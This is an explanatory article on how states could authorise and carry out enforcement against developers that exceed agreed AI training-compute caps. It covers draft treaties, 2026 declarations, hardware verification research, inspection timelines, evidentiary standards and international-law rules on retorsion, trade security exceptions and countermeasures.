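# Collective authorisation of enforcement against AI developers that breach agreed limits

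## Agreed limits on AI and who might enforce them

In AI governance, collective authorisation is a decision by a body, or by an agreed number of parties, that permits or requires a response when someone breaks a limit on AI. The limit might be a cap on the computing power used to train a model, or any other restriction on development or deployment that states or developers have accepted. Someone has to establish that a breach took place, and someone has to decide who may respond and by what means, which is an old problem in arms control and trade law.

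Suppose two states have agreed to keep every training run below a fixed size, and a company in the first state exceeds the limit. The second state finds out during the run and wants it stopped, as does a rival company that has kept to the limit. The second state could protest, block the sale of chips, press a cloud provider to switch off the machines or, at the extreme, sabotage the data centre. The rival could close the company's accounts for the rival's products. Whether they may do any of this, and who has to agree first, depends on who is acting against whom and on the written terms of the states' agreement.

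During training, a developer runs a model over large amounts of data and adjusts the numbers inside it, called weights, until its outputs improve. Compute is the processing power this takes, and engineers measure the total for a run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps of the calculation. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) drafts a treaty with two limits on training compute. States would prohibit development above 10^24 FLOP, and developers working between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP would have to show that they follow safety rules. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 28 hours, although real clusters run below their peak rate and would need longer. A procedure that takes weeks to authorise a response could easily be too slow to stop such a run.

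Miotti's draft describes both compute thresholds as imperfect proxies for what a model can do. It provides for a review at least once a year, because better algorithms are expected to make dangerous systems possible with less compute. The agreed limit would therefore change, so a training run that complied one year could breach it the next.

### Four relationships

A state can act against its own developer under ordinary domestic law, so it needs no collective authority. In June 2026 the US government directed Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all users for 18 days, as Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* recounts. The US government did not need another government's consent to give that order,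 though people may dispute the evidence for it.

A state usually has no such power over a foreign developer. It can control what passes through its own territory and companies, which often gives it considerable leverage. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Those rules did not respond to a breach of an agreed limit, since China and the United States have no such limit between them, but the same tools would serve if one existed.

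When one state complains to another about a breach, the complaint is about the host government's conduct. Under Miotti's draft, each party undertakes to prohibit systems above the cap and accepts responsibility for regulating developers in its jurisdiction. If a company secretly exceeds the cap, its government can reply that it passed a law and is now prosecuting. The other state will answer that a prohibition is of little use if it fails to stop the company. The draft leaves the two states to settle this by negotiation or other peaceful means. It also has parties report suspected dangerous development to the United Nations Security Council, but does not specify what should happen after a report.

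A developer has no public authority over its rivals. It does control its own products, and some developers already use that control to select customers. Biometric Update notes that OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Project Glasswing combine identity checks, monitoring and the power to revoke access, with each company setting its own criteria. Companies also make promises alongside one another, as in the voluntary White House Accord, whose signatories CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists. Such promises do not by themselves make one signatory the enforcer of another's promise.

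### Who has the means

Most states could do little about the company in the example even with full authority. Frontier developers, which build the most capable current models, need very large numbers of advanced chips. A small group of firms designs and makes those chips, and many developers rent them from a cloud company instead of owning them. A supplier that refuses to sell, or a cloud provider that closes an account, can slow a project thousands of miles away, and so can the governments with jurisdiction over those firms.

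A chip embargo gives leverage only while the buyer has no other supplier. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese orders were few because China was trying to build its own supply. The Straits Times reported that he put China "probably many years behind". Bessent has an obvious interest in that estimate. If he is right, the United States keeps a strong means of enforcement for some time. If he is wrong, an embargo would mostly hurt the seller. Either way, each use of the embargo gives its target another reason to make its own chips.

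Suppliers matter most before and during training. Afterwards, control of the model depends on who holds the weights, because anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run it. Many developers keep the weights on their own or rented servers and sell access through an application programming interface (API), a connection over which customers send requests and receive answers. Developers can revoke this access, and Miotti's draft lists withdrawing API access and halting a training run among the emergency powers that states should develop and test. Nobody can recall copies of weights that have left the developer's control, so an authorising body (the council, court or group of parties with power to approve a response) that decides after the weights are public has very few effective responses left to approve.

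### Alone, together, with permission or under a duty

The power to act is distinct from the right to act, and the same measure, such as refusing to ship chips to a state that hosted a training run in breach of the limits, can rest on quite different grounds.

The second state may enforce the limits unilaterally, by judging for itself that a breach occurred and stopping its exports. It may also persuade five other supplier states to stop on the same day. This coordination makes the embargo much more effective, because the buyer loses its alternatives, but it gives none of the six a new legal right. If one of them has promised in a trade treaty to keep exporting chips, it breaks that promise by stopping, even if the others stop too.

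Permission lets members suspend shipments that they would otherwise owe, at least where the parties have accepted beforehand that the authorising body can give it. The body gives permission after finding that a breach occurred. A member may still decline to act, for instance because the sales are profitable. If members are instead obliged to enforce, a member that goes on selling commits a breach of its own. Collective authorisation covers both permission and obligation, but not mere coordination, however many states take part.

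Miotti's draft requires each party to take "appropriate measures to ensure the enforcement" of the treaty, but it leaves the agency that would verify compliance to later negotiations. Until those succeed, each party would judge for itself whether a breach had occurred and which measures were appropriate. In practice, this would be close to unilateral enforcement, except that parties could cite the treaty as justification. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation in California, has drafted a more detailed agreement that extends to sabotage and force.

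### What states had agreed by December 2026

These are drafts, and no binding international cap on frontier AI was publicly known in early December 2026. In the preceding months, governments had held a series of dialogues and issued declarations.

On 21 September the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Hindustan Times (2026) counted 22 leaders behind it, including those of Australia, Canada, Germany, Singapore, South Africa and Spain. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the same total, made up of 21 countries and the European Commission. The United States, China, Britain and France were absent at the launch. The leaders want mandatory testing before deployment, and they ask UN members to explore a new institution that could write common standards,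 help verify compliance and convene governments when a system passes a preset capability threshold. Of the 2026 texts, this one comes closest to proposing an authorising body, but it is not binding and defines no threshold. If the institution could only convene governments, they would still need a rule for what they could then decide.

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington the same week. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a bilateral channel for incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) compares the American version with Beijing's, which uses the name "AI Dialogue" but otherwise matches it closely. Berkowitz (2026)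 pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither government explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

An analysis in War on the Rocks (2026) classes the arrangement as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other, rather than as arms control, because it has no verification or enforcement. Such measures can be useful. The US–Soviet hotline of 1963 led to permanent risk-reduction centres in 1987, and President Barack Obama used the line in 2016 to warn Moscow about election interference. They are also easy to abandon. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing the information about its armed forces that the Vienna Document, a European transparency agreement, calls for. In the opening example, a channel would let the second state tell the first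 what it had seen, and perhaps learn that it was mistaken, but would not entitle the second state to act on what it had seen.

The two presidents came nearer to a limit in Shenzhen on 19 November, but on the military use of AI. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA reported that no written statement from the talks contains this. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites the Chinese news agency Xinhua as reporting that Xi spoke more generally of keeping AI under human control. Bessent's wording also shifts from "any military decisions" to "no major military operation", which would be a much narrower rule. Neither version would restrict training, and without a text nobody could establish a breach of either.

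France led the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), which is unusual because companies signed it alongside governments. Nine states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, signed it on 9 November. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

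The developers commit to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, "including during training and internal use". These mechanisms would be very important to an authorising body, since an order to stop a run is useless if nobody can carry it out. But the declaration leaves the decision to shut down a model with the developer, or with whatever national authority oversees it. The signatories also commit to information sharing, reporting and early warning on incidents, but leave open whether a cooperation mechanism would help and what it would cover. The declaration contains no cap and no sanction. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had no objection to the contents but that they would never work without "teeth" and regulators to follow up.

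Six days later ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The US under-secretary of state Jacob Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to follow within about a week, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). The declaration is part of Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on the supply of chips and the minerals that go into them. The declaration addresses the "theft, illicit transfer, or acquisition by hostile actors" of sensitive technology, as quoted in The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026).

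The declaration is about who gets the technology, and a signatory could train a model of any size without departing from it. It sets up five working groups, including one on supply-chain cooperation and another on security and resilience, according to The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains*. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reports that it imposes no immediate trade restrictions. The declaration matters for enforcement because its signatories include several states whose cooperation a chip embargo would need. Of the signatories, only Japan and the United Kingdom also signed in Paris. In *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily called the group an "exclusive small circle" that was blockading the AI supply chain.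 If the same states later imposed an embargo in response to a real breach, they would face the same accusation, and the natural answer would be a finding by a body that included China.

On 4 December AI companies joined King Charles III in London for the launch of ten principles from the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity. Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) reported that the companies helped to draft the principles but none has formally signed them. The principles call for international agreement on red lines for bioweapons, self-replicating AI and attacks on critical systems, but they are not an agreement between governments and have no enforcement mechanism. The UN General Assembly is scheduled to hold an informal meeting on responsible AI on 15 December, ahead of a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027.

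The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 group of large economies to go further and sign a "Manchester compact" at its summit on 27–28 November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists his four proposed safeguards: human control with the ability to intervene, transparency and incident reporting by developers, independent assessment, and public benefit. They do not include a compute cap. The United States belongs to the G20, and Trump said in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", VOA reported.

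## Establishing that a limit has been breached

Suppose the second state in the opening example suspects that the company in the first has exceeded the limit, because satellite images show a new data centre that draws a great deal of power. The building would look much the same if its chips were answering customers' questions. If the second state stops its chip exports at once and turns out to be wrong, it has broken its trade promises for nothing and given the first state a grievance. Even if it is right, other suppliers who have seen no evidence have little reason to join the embargo.

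In April 1988 a mine damaged an American frigate in the Persian Gulf, and four days later American forces attacked Iranian oil platforms in response. Iran took the matter to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court for disputes between states. In 2003 the court described the evidence that Iran had laid the mine as "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". The Americans may well have been right that Iran was responsible, but no independent body had tested their evidence before they attacked.

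An accusing state can decide quickly and often knows things that nobody else does, but it is judging its own case. A technical secretariat, the permanent expert staff of a treaty, can read chip logs and send inspectors, but its engineers are less well placed to judge the legal question of whether a government took reasonable care. A political council can attach consequences to its finding, but its members will also be thinking of their alliances and their own companies. A court hears both sides and gives reasons, but the International Court of Justice took eleven years to decide the oil platforms case after Iran applied, and it can only judge states that have accepted its jurisdiction. The best arrangement is probably for the secretariat to report what the chips did and for the council to decide whether that was a breach and what should follow.

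### Which limit, and what conduct

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the most detailed text on which to try out such a procedure, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would hold back AI far more capable than humans until somebody knows how to build it safely.

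The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need a report in advance and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs need no permission. The ban starts at the same threshold as Miotti's, but monitoring starts at a threshold ten times higher than Miotti's. A separate cap of 10^23 FLOP covers further training of existing models, including every model that predates the agreement. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 together in 2025, must be in a facility that the state has declared.

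Some of these limits make a breach much harder to prove than others. To show that a run passed 10^24 FLOP, an accuser needs a total for every chip over the whole run. The draft defines the count as the raw total of operations or the total after conversion to a standard 16-bit number format, whichever is higher. To show that a run lacked approval, the accuser only has to prove that it passed 10^22 FLOP, a hundredth as much. An undeclared cluster is easier still to prove, because inspectors can count the chips without knowing what they computed. An accuser who could allege more than one breach would therefore do well to choose the most modest one that the facts support.

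The accuser does not have to prove what the developer intended, because under Article II unauthorised development that exceeds the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". This avoids an almost impossible task, but it treats a company that exceeded the limits through a miscalculation the same as one that planned to. The article provides no way to rebut the assumption.

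### When the state answers for a company

The accuser must also connect the training run to a government, since only states would be parties to the treaty. Under the general rules on attribution that the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a state is responsible for the conduct of its ministries and army. It is responsible for a private company's conduct mainly where the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or where the state later adopts the conduct as its own. In 1986 the ICJ declined to attribute the abuses of Nicaraguan rebels to the United States, which had financed, trained and armed them, because the United States had not effectively controlled the operations in question. On that reasoning, a government that subsidised a data centre would not automatically be responsible for what a tenant trained there.

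A state can also breach a treaty by failing to prevent what others do. In 2007 the ICJ held Serbia responsible for failing to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, although it did not attribute the killings to Serbia. The court explained that a duty to prevent requires a state to use all means reasonably available to it, and that the state does not breach this duty merely because the harm occurs. A case about AI would then depend on what the government knew and what it could have done. For example, it would matter whether the government had inspected large data centres or followed up a warning from an electricity company.

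The MIRI draft relies mostly on this second route. Each party promises not to permit any entity in its jurisdiction to train above the thresholds, and Article I adds that each party "prohibits and prevents" such development. "Permit" suggests that the government must have known about the training run, or at least chosen not to look, whereas "prevents" could mean that any prohibited run is a breach, however careful the government was. The draft should specify which standard applies, because a host government's first defence will be that it did not know about the run.

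That defence weakens once another state has complained, since any training after that date continues with the government's knowledge. Article IV also obliges a party that discovers a training run above the thresholds to report and halt it. A complaint that specifies an address and a date therefore has some legal effect even before anyone rules on it.

### Complaint, clarification and inspection

Article X of the draft covers how the coalition of member states gets evidence. Governments may monitor one another by satellite and other remote means, and they promise not to interfere with this monitoring or conceal things from it. The draft also protects individuals who come forward, such as employees, contractors and suppliers. A technician who saw the job schedule, for example, could quickly settle a question that satellite images cannot. The draft forbids retaliation against these individuals,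 voids non-disclosure agreements that would silence them and has member states offer them asylum.

The formal process starts under Article XI, when the complaining state notifies the accused state and sends the complaint to the Executive Council (the political body) and the head of the Coalition Technical Body (the secretariat). The accused state must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows up to ten days for clarification, but halved the limit because digital developments spread quickly. They accept that even five days may be too long.

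A complaining state that is not satisfied with the answer can ask the Council to adjudicate. The Council can share what it knows, hold closed technical sessions and have the secretariat collect documents. It has no deadline for any of this.

The complaining state may also request a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a suspected site. An inspection requires credible information and the consensus of the Council. The Council's first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. Once the Council calls for an inspection, the host has 24 hours to open the site. During that time, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. Both the accused and the accuser must approve the inspectors, and no party has to accept more than 20 inspections a year on its territory.

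If the Council then determines that a violation occurred, it can require extra monitoring or restrictions, require the surrender of AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend Protective Actions, the draft's term for sabotage, seizure and force. Only the first two measures create duties, and those duties fall on the accused state. Other states remain free to trade with it after a call for sanctions. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the Council "may serve as a neutral arbitrator". That description fits a dispute between two smaller members much better than one in which a Council member is accused.

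### Three days against six

Scher and colleagues hope that this timetable is fast enough for states to wait for a ruling before using force. At a more realistic 4×10^14 FLOP per second each, about 40 per cent of an H100's rated speed, the 10,000 chips from the earlier calculation would need about 2.9 days to reach 10^24 FLOP.

Even if the complaint arrives as the run begins and the Council agrees on an inspection immediately, inspectors might not enter for six days, because the accused state can take five days to clarify and the host can take another 24 hours. By then the chips would have performed about 2×10^24 FLOP, twice the cap. The developer could have finished a prohibited model on the third day and copied the weights elsewhere.

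The result depends heavily on the size of the cluster:

| Chips | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Training completed in six days |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 0.2×10^24 FLOP |
| 5,000 | 5.8 days | 1.0×10^24 FLOP |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 2.1×10^24 FLOP |
| 100,000 | 6.9 hours | 21×10^24 FLOP |

The procedure and the run finish at the same time if the run uses about 4,800 chips. For further training of an existing model, where the cap is ten times lower, the number is about 480. Faster chips would lower both numbers.

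Article X offers a faster route because it does not require a state to go through the five days of Article XI first. The Council could call for an inspection on the day it receives credible information. In the 24 hours before inspectors gain access, 10,000 chips would complete about a third of a prohibited run, which inspectors could still stop, but a cluster of 100,000 chips would have reached more than three times the cap. This timeline assumes that the Council decides within the hour, which the draft does not require.

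Large clusters therefore need an interim freeze, a temporary order to stop the chips while investigators establish the facts. The draft contains parts of one. The secretariat can pause a declared run if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities, and facilities must power off hardware whose use it cannot verify well enough. But these powers suit sites that the secretariat already monitors, and a Council member can veto their use. A complaint under Article XI triggers neither power, so the chips may keep running while the accused government writes its reply.

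A better rule might freeze any cluster above about 5,000 chips within hours of a complaint that meets a minimum standard of evidence. The operator would preserve its logs and the partly trained model, and the freeze would lapse after perhaps ten days unless the Council renewed it. An accuser could meet that standard early, because 10,000 chips pass the 10^22 FLOP monitoring threshold in 42 minutes, and training past it without approval is already a breach. The ordinary procedure would be enough for a 1,000-chip cluster, which would get only a fifth of the way to the cap in six days of training.

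A mistaken freeze may cost less than one would expect. At the 2025 price, 10,000 H100s cost about $310 million, so if they last four years, six idle days waste about $1.3 million, not counting lost customers. The greater danger is that a rival state files repeated complaints to slow a competitor. Requiring the complainant to pay for a freeze that proves baseless would discourage this but also deter some honest complaints.

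### What inspectors and monitors can detect

Domestic compute rules do little to help prove a breach. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the rules in three jurisdictions, including the European Union and the United States, rely on developers' self-reported figures, with no independent technical check. An international body would have to find the chips and then work out how they were being used.

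Undeclared computing sites are harder to find the smaller they are. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that outsiders can mostly detect them down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site of that size draws around 10 megawatts and needs more cooling equipment than is normal for its building. At a tenth of that scale, the equipment looks like that on the roof of a hospital or hotel. The 10,000 figure comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may do better, but it assumes that nobody is hiding the site. If a state actively conceals a site, Koopmanschap and Barten think that even clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could go undetected.

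Clusters large enough for outsiders to find leave little time to respond. The smallest cluster they can find with some confidence reaches the cap in under three days, while a 1,000-chip cluster leaves a month but may never be noticed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists suppliers' records and on-site inspections as further ways to find clusters, but acknowledges that well-hidden sites would be difficult to find with these too. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) favour tracking chips from the factory over searching for secret buildings, because only a few firms make the chips. Tracking works less well for chips already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that public sources leave on the order of a million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips unaccounted for.

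At a known site, inspectors need to distinguish training from inference, the ordinary running of a finished model. Scher and Thiergart expected in 2024 that power readings would probably not suffice against a determined state, and that most verification methods needed years of research, though physical access could often make up for missing technology. Experiments since then look more promising. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and could tell training from other work with 97 per cent accuracy, on models new to their classifier.

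Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings that chips already produce, such as temperature and power draw, to detect training on nine types of Nvidia hardware. They report 98.2 per cent accuracy, with false alarms on 3.06 per cent of the runs that were not training. Accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 per cent on the hardest cases of deliberate disguise, which a treaty would most need to catch.

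The best figures come from *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), which describes a monitor that records the permitted work on a chip and then flags departures from it. The monitor flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second stretches of prohibited training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. It depends on a complete and honest initial recording, and Kimpson tested it on only one chip with a very small model. If each chip in a 10,000-chip data centre gave false alarms at the same rate, inspectors would face more than 1,100 an hour. However, a prohibited training run across that many chips should set off thousands of alarms together, which stray errors rarely would.

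None of these experiments measures how much training took place. Scher and Thiergart describe a kind of bookkeeping for this, in which the operator accounts for its chips' working hours and inspectors check that too few are left over to hide a violation. In a 30-day month, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours. A 10^24 FLOP run takes about 694,000 of these at the speed assumed above, so an operator that can account for more than about 90 per cent of the month's chip-hours has shown that it did not carry out such a run on those chips. A cautious inspector would assume that the chips ran at full rated speed during the unexplained hours, and would therefore allow only about 4 per cent of the total to go unexplained.

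### How much proof

The draft requires "credible information" before an inspection. It sets no standard for finding a violation, so each Council member could apply its own.

The ICJ has faced a similar difficulty in a case where one side held nearly all the evidence. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and Britain could not readily search Albania's files to learn who had known about the mines. In its 1949 judgment the court allowed Britain to rely on inferences from circumstantial facts, provided the inferences left "no room for reasonable doubt". A state that hosts a data centre has the same control over the evidence. If it refuses to admit inspectors, a council could reasonably count the refusal against it, though the refusal alone would not show how much training took place.

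One reading should not lead to sanctions, because false alarms can far outnumber real breaches. Suppose that one job in 1,000 at a monitored site is prohibited training, and that inspectors use a test as good as Rahman and Tajdari's, which caught 98.9 per cent of training runs. Among 1,000 jobs, it would flag the prohibited one and about 31 permitted ones, so a flagged job has about a 3 per cent chance of being a breach. A second flag from an independent test of the same quality raises the chance to about 51 per cent, and a third to 97 per cent. Real tests are seldom so independent, because several of them measure the same electrical activity. A tip from an employee or an unexplained chip shipment may therefore be stronger additional evidence than a reading from another power sensor.

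It would make sense to require more proof for harsher measures. One flag could justify questioning the operator. Two different kinds of evidence might justify an inspection or a short freeze, and the Council would reserve sanctions for cases as strong as the one with three independent flags. Rahman and Tajdari point out that users can adjust how readily their classifier raises an alarm, and that a regulator looking for covert training would accept more false alarms than a cloud company would. The parties should agree on that setting before a dispute, since afterwards each would want the setting that suits its case.

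### Secret intelligence

The first sign of a breach may well come from a spy or an intercepted message, and the state that has it will not want to reveal how it got the information. But other states have good reason to ask. In February 2003 the United States showed the UN Security Council intercepts and satellite pictures as evidence of Iraqi weapons programmes, and after the invasion American-led search teams found no stockpiles. Collecting evidence can also break international law. When Britain swept a minefield in Albanian waters without permission to secure evidence, the International Court of Justice held that it had violated Albania's sovereignty.

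The MIRI draft promises to protect confidential sources, but it requires the secretariat to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. If Japan reported a hidden Chinese cluster based on an informant's account, the report would go to China. The draft restricts disclosure of a whistleblower's name, but the details of a report often identify the person who supplied them. A state in Japan's position might reasonably keep quiet, or tell only the United States. The draft could partly fix this by having the secretariat withhold a report from the accused state until inspectors have reached the site.

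Intelligence is safer to use as grounds for an inspection than as proof of a breach. Scher and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which demanded a special inspection in North Korea after member states supplied intelligence, and also drew on such material in the case of Iran's undeclared enrichment. An AI inspectorate could likewise respond to a tip about a warehouse by inspecting it. The Council could then rely on the inspectors' own count of the chips, and the state that sent the tip would not have to reveal its source.

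## What a state may do without authorisation

A state that thinks another has broken an agreed limit on AI may respond with peaceful measures without waiting for a council to authorise them. A measure is lawful if it breaks no promise the state has made, or if the treaty containing that promise makes an exception, as trade treaties do for security. Failing that, the measure must be a valid countermeasure, which is an act that would normally be unlawful but that international law permits in response to another state's wrong.

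States have reason to take these measures in order, because a mistaken accusation exposes them to greater legal risk at each step. A state can withdraw a favour without proving a breach. To rely on a security exception, it may have to point to a real emergency, and a countermeasure is lawful only if the other state actually broke the law. Force falls under separate rules, mainly those on self-defence.

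### Unfriendly but lawful acts

Retorsion is an unfriendly act that breaks no obligation, such as expelling diplomats, cancelling voluntary aid or refusing visas to a developer's engineers. A state can do these things without giving notice or showing that anyone did wrong.

Ending trade can be retorsion too. In its 1986 judgment on Nicaragua, the ICJ also held that a state may stop trading with another whenever it sees fit, unless a treaty or some other specific obligation requires it to continue. The court found that the 1985 US embargo on Nicaragua did not breach customary law, but did breach the two countries' 1956 treaty of friendship and commerce. A government planning a chip embargo therefore has to check every treaty it has with the target, including old ones.

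Some lawful acts are still unwise. It would probably be lawful for the United States to stop using its AI incident channel with China, since neither government has published a binding promise to keep it open, but the United States would lose a quick way to check a suspicion.

### The security exception in trade law

Nearly every state that makes or wants advanced chips belongs to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Chips are covered by the WTO's main treaty on goods, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). Under Article XI, members may tax exports to one another but generally may not ban them or restrict them by quota or licence. A chip embargo between members therefore needs an exception, and governments usually rely on the security exception in Article XXI.

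That article allows "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", but only in listed circumstances. These are dealings in nuclear materials, dealings in arms or in goods meant to supply a military establishment, and "war or other emergency in international relations". A separate paragraph covers measures that carry out obligations under the UN Charter, such as sanctions ordered by the Security Council.

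The United States has long argued that each WTO member alone decides whether the security exception applies, but WTO panels have disagreed. In 2019, a panel ruled on Russia's restrictions on goods crossing its territory from Ukraine. The panel let Russia judge in good faith what its security required, but decided for itself whether an emergency existed. It described an emergency as roughly a state of armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis. Russia won because its conflict with Ukraine met that test. In December 2022, another panel rejected the American defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium because a worldwide glut of steel was not that kind of emergency, and the United States rejected the ruling. In the same month, China complained to the WTO about American controls on chip exports, and the United States again replied that the WTO could not review questions of national security.

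A secret training run far above the cap, hosted by a rival that refuses to answer questions about it, could plausibly count as an emergency, but a run that exceeded the cap by 5 per cent and that the developer voluntarily reported would not. The heading on military supplies helps if the buyer is an army or its contractor, but fits an ordinary commercial developer poorly. The parties to an AI agreement could strengthen the case for using the emergency heading by recording that they regard any unauthorised run above the cap as an emergency in international relations. A WTO panel would not have to accept this, but a party that had signed it would struggle to argue the opposite.

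The exception requires no prior wrong, so the accusing state can use it even if it never proves a breach of the cap. But it excuses only breaches of the GATT. After Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, members of the European Community banned Argentine imports and cited Article XXI. The ban also suspended Argentina's rights under two separate agreements, on textiles and on mutton and lamb, which the GATT exception did not cover. Breaking promises about cloud services, investments or flights likewise requires separate exceptions.

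### The conditions for a countermeasure

A measure that breaks a promise and falls under no exception can still be lawful as a countermeasure. The International Law Commission, a body of 34 legal experts, set out the conditions in its 2001 Articles on State Responsibility. The Articles are not a treaty, but Jackson and Paddeu's *The Countermeasures of Others* reports that states generally accept the rules on countermeasures as customary law.

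The breach must actually have happened. A state that acts on its own assessment does so at its own risk, and an honest mistake is no defence. If the second state in the opening example suspends an aviation treaty over a prohibited run that never took place, it has broken the law and the host state has not. The host state must also be legally responsible for the breach, and it may not be if its government took proper care but was deceived by a company.

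A countermeasure must aim to make the other state stop the breach and repair its effects, not to punish it. While a training run continues, the injured state can demand that it be halted. After the run ends, the injured state can still demand repair, which for a prohibited model would presumably mean deleting the weights. If copies have leaked, deletion no longer restores the earlier situation, and continuing a countermeasure to force it starts to look like punishment.

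Before taking a countermeasure, the injured state must call on the other state to comply, announce the measure and offer to negotiate. It can do these things at almost the same time. It may also take urgent steps before the announcement if they are needed to preserve its rights, such as freezing money that the owner could move within hours. Jackson and Paddeu note that not all states accept that customary law requires notice and negotiation. Cyberattacks have revived that argument because they move fast and a warning may spoil a covert response. Dias (2024), in *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace*, concludes that the existing rules are flexible enough for cyberattacks. They probably suit AI as well, since a state could send its demand and freeze a shipment on the same afternoon, well within the 2.9 days that 10,000 chips need to reach 10^24 FLOP.

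A countermeasure must also be proportionate to the injury, taking account of how serious the wrong was and which rights are at stake, but arbitrators have not demanded exact equivalence. In the 1970s France stopped the American airline Pan Am from switching to smaller aircraft in London on its way to Paris, and the United States responded with an order against Air France's flights to Los Angeles. In 1978 a tribunal held that comparing the airlines' losses was not enough, because a principle of wider air transport policy was also at stake. Neither government had supplied the evidence for a precise judgement, and the tribunal found only that the American response did not appear clearly disproportionate. In 1997, by contrast, the ICJ held that Czechoslovakia had acted disproportionately when it diverted the Danube after Hungary abandoned a joint dam project. Hungary was in breach, but the diversion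 deprived it of its fair share of a common river. The 1978 tribunal's reasoning would help a state injured by a breach of AI limits, because a broken cap may cause no measurable loss, and a tribunal that compared only economic damage would then allow almost no response.

As far as possible, the state should choose reversible measures, and it must end them once the other state has complied. It may not use or threaten force, violate fundamental human rights or interfere with the other state's embassy. It must also keep taking part in any dispute procedure that applies between the two states, so it could not, as a countermeasure, ignore a complaint about its own data centres.

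Dias observes that governments rarely label their measures as countermeasures, which makes them hard to tell apart from retorsion or treaty exceptions. The European Union's regulation against economic coercion, in force since December 2023, is one of the few instruments that refer to countermeasures explicitly. A government enforcing an AI cap should be equally explicit, because the target needs to know what wrong it must repair to get the measure lifted.

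### Whom a broken cap injures

Only an injured state has a settled right to take countermeasures. If the United States and China alone agreed on a cap, a breach by either would injure the other, because each owed the promise to the other individually. When many states are party to the agreement, injury is harder to establish. Under Article 42 of the Articles, a state counts as injured if the breach specially affects it, as an oil spill affects the states whose beaches it reaches. An example would be a state whose power grid someone had attacked with the prohibited model.

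Article 42 also treats every other party as injured if the breach radically changes all of their positions with respect to performing their own obligations. The Commission had in mind agreements such as disarmament treaties, in which each party holds back only because the others do. A compute cap looks very similar, because a state that exceeds it may gain a lead that its rivals can close only by exceeding it too, and they would hardly have accepted the cap if one party could ignore it.

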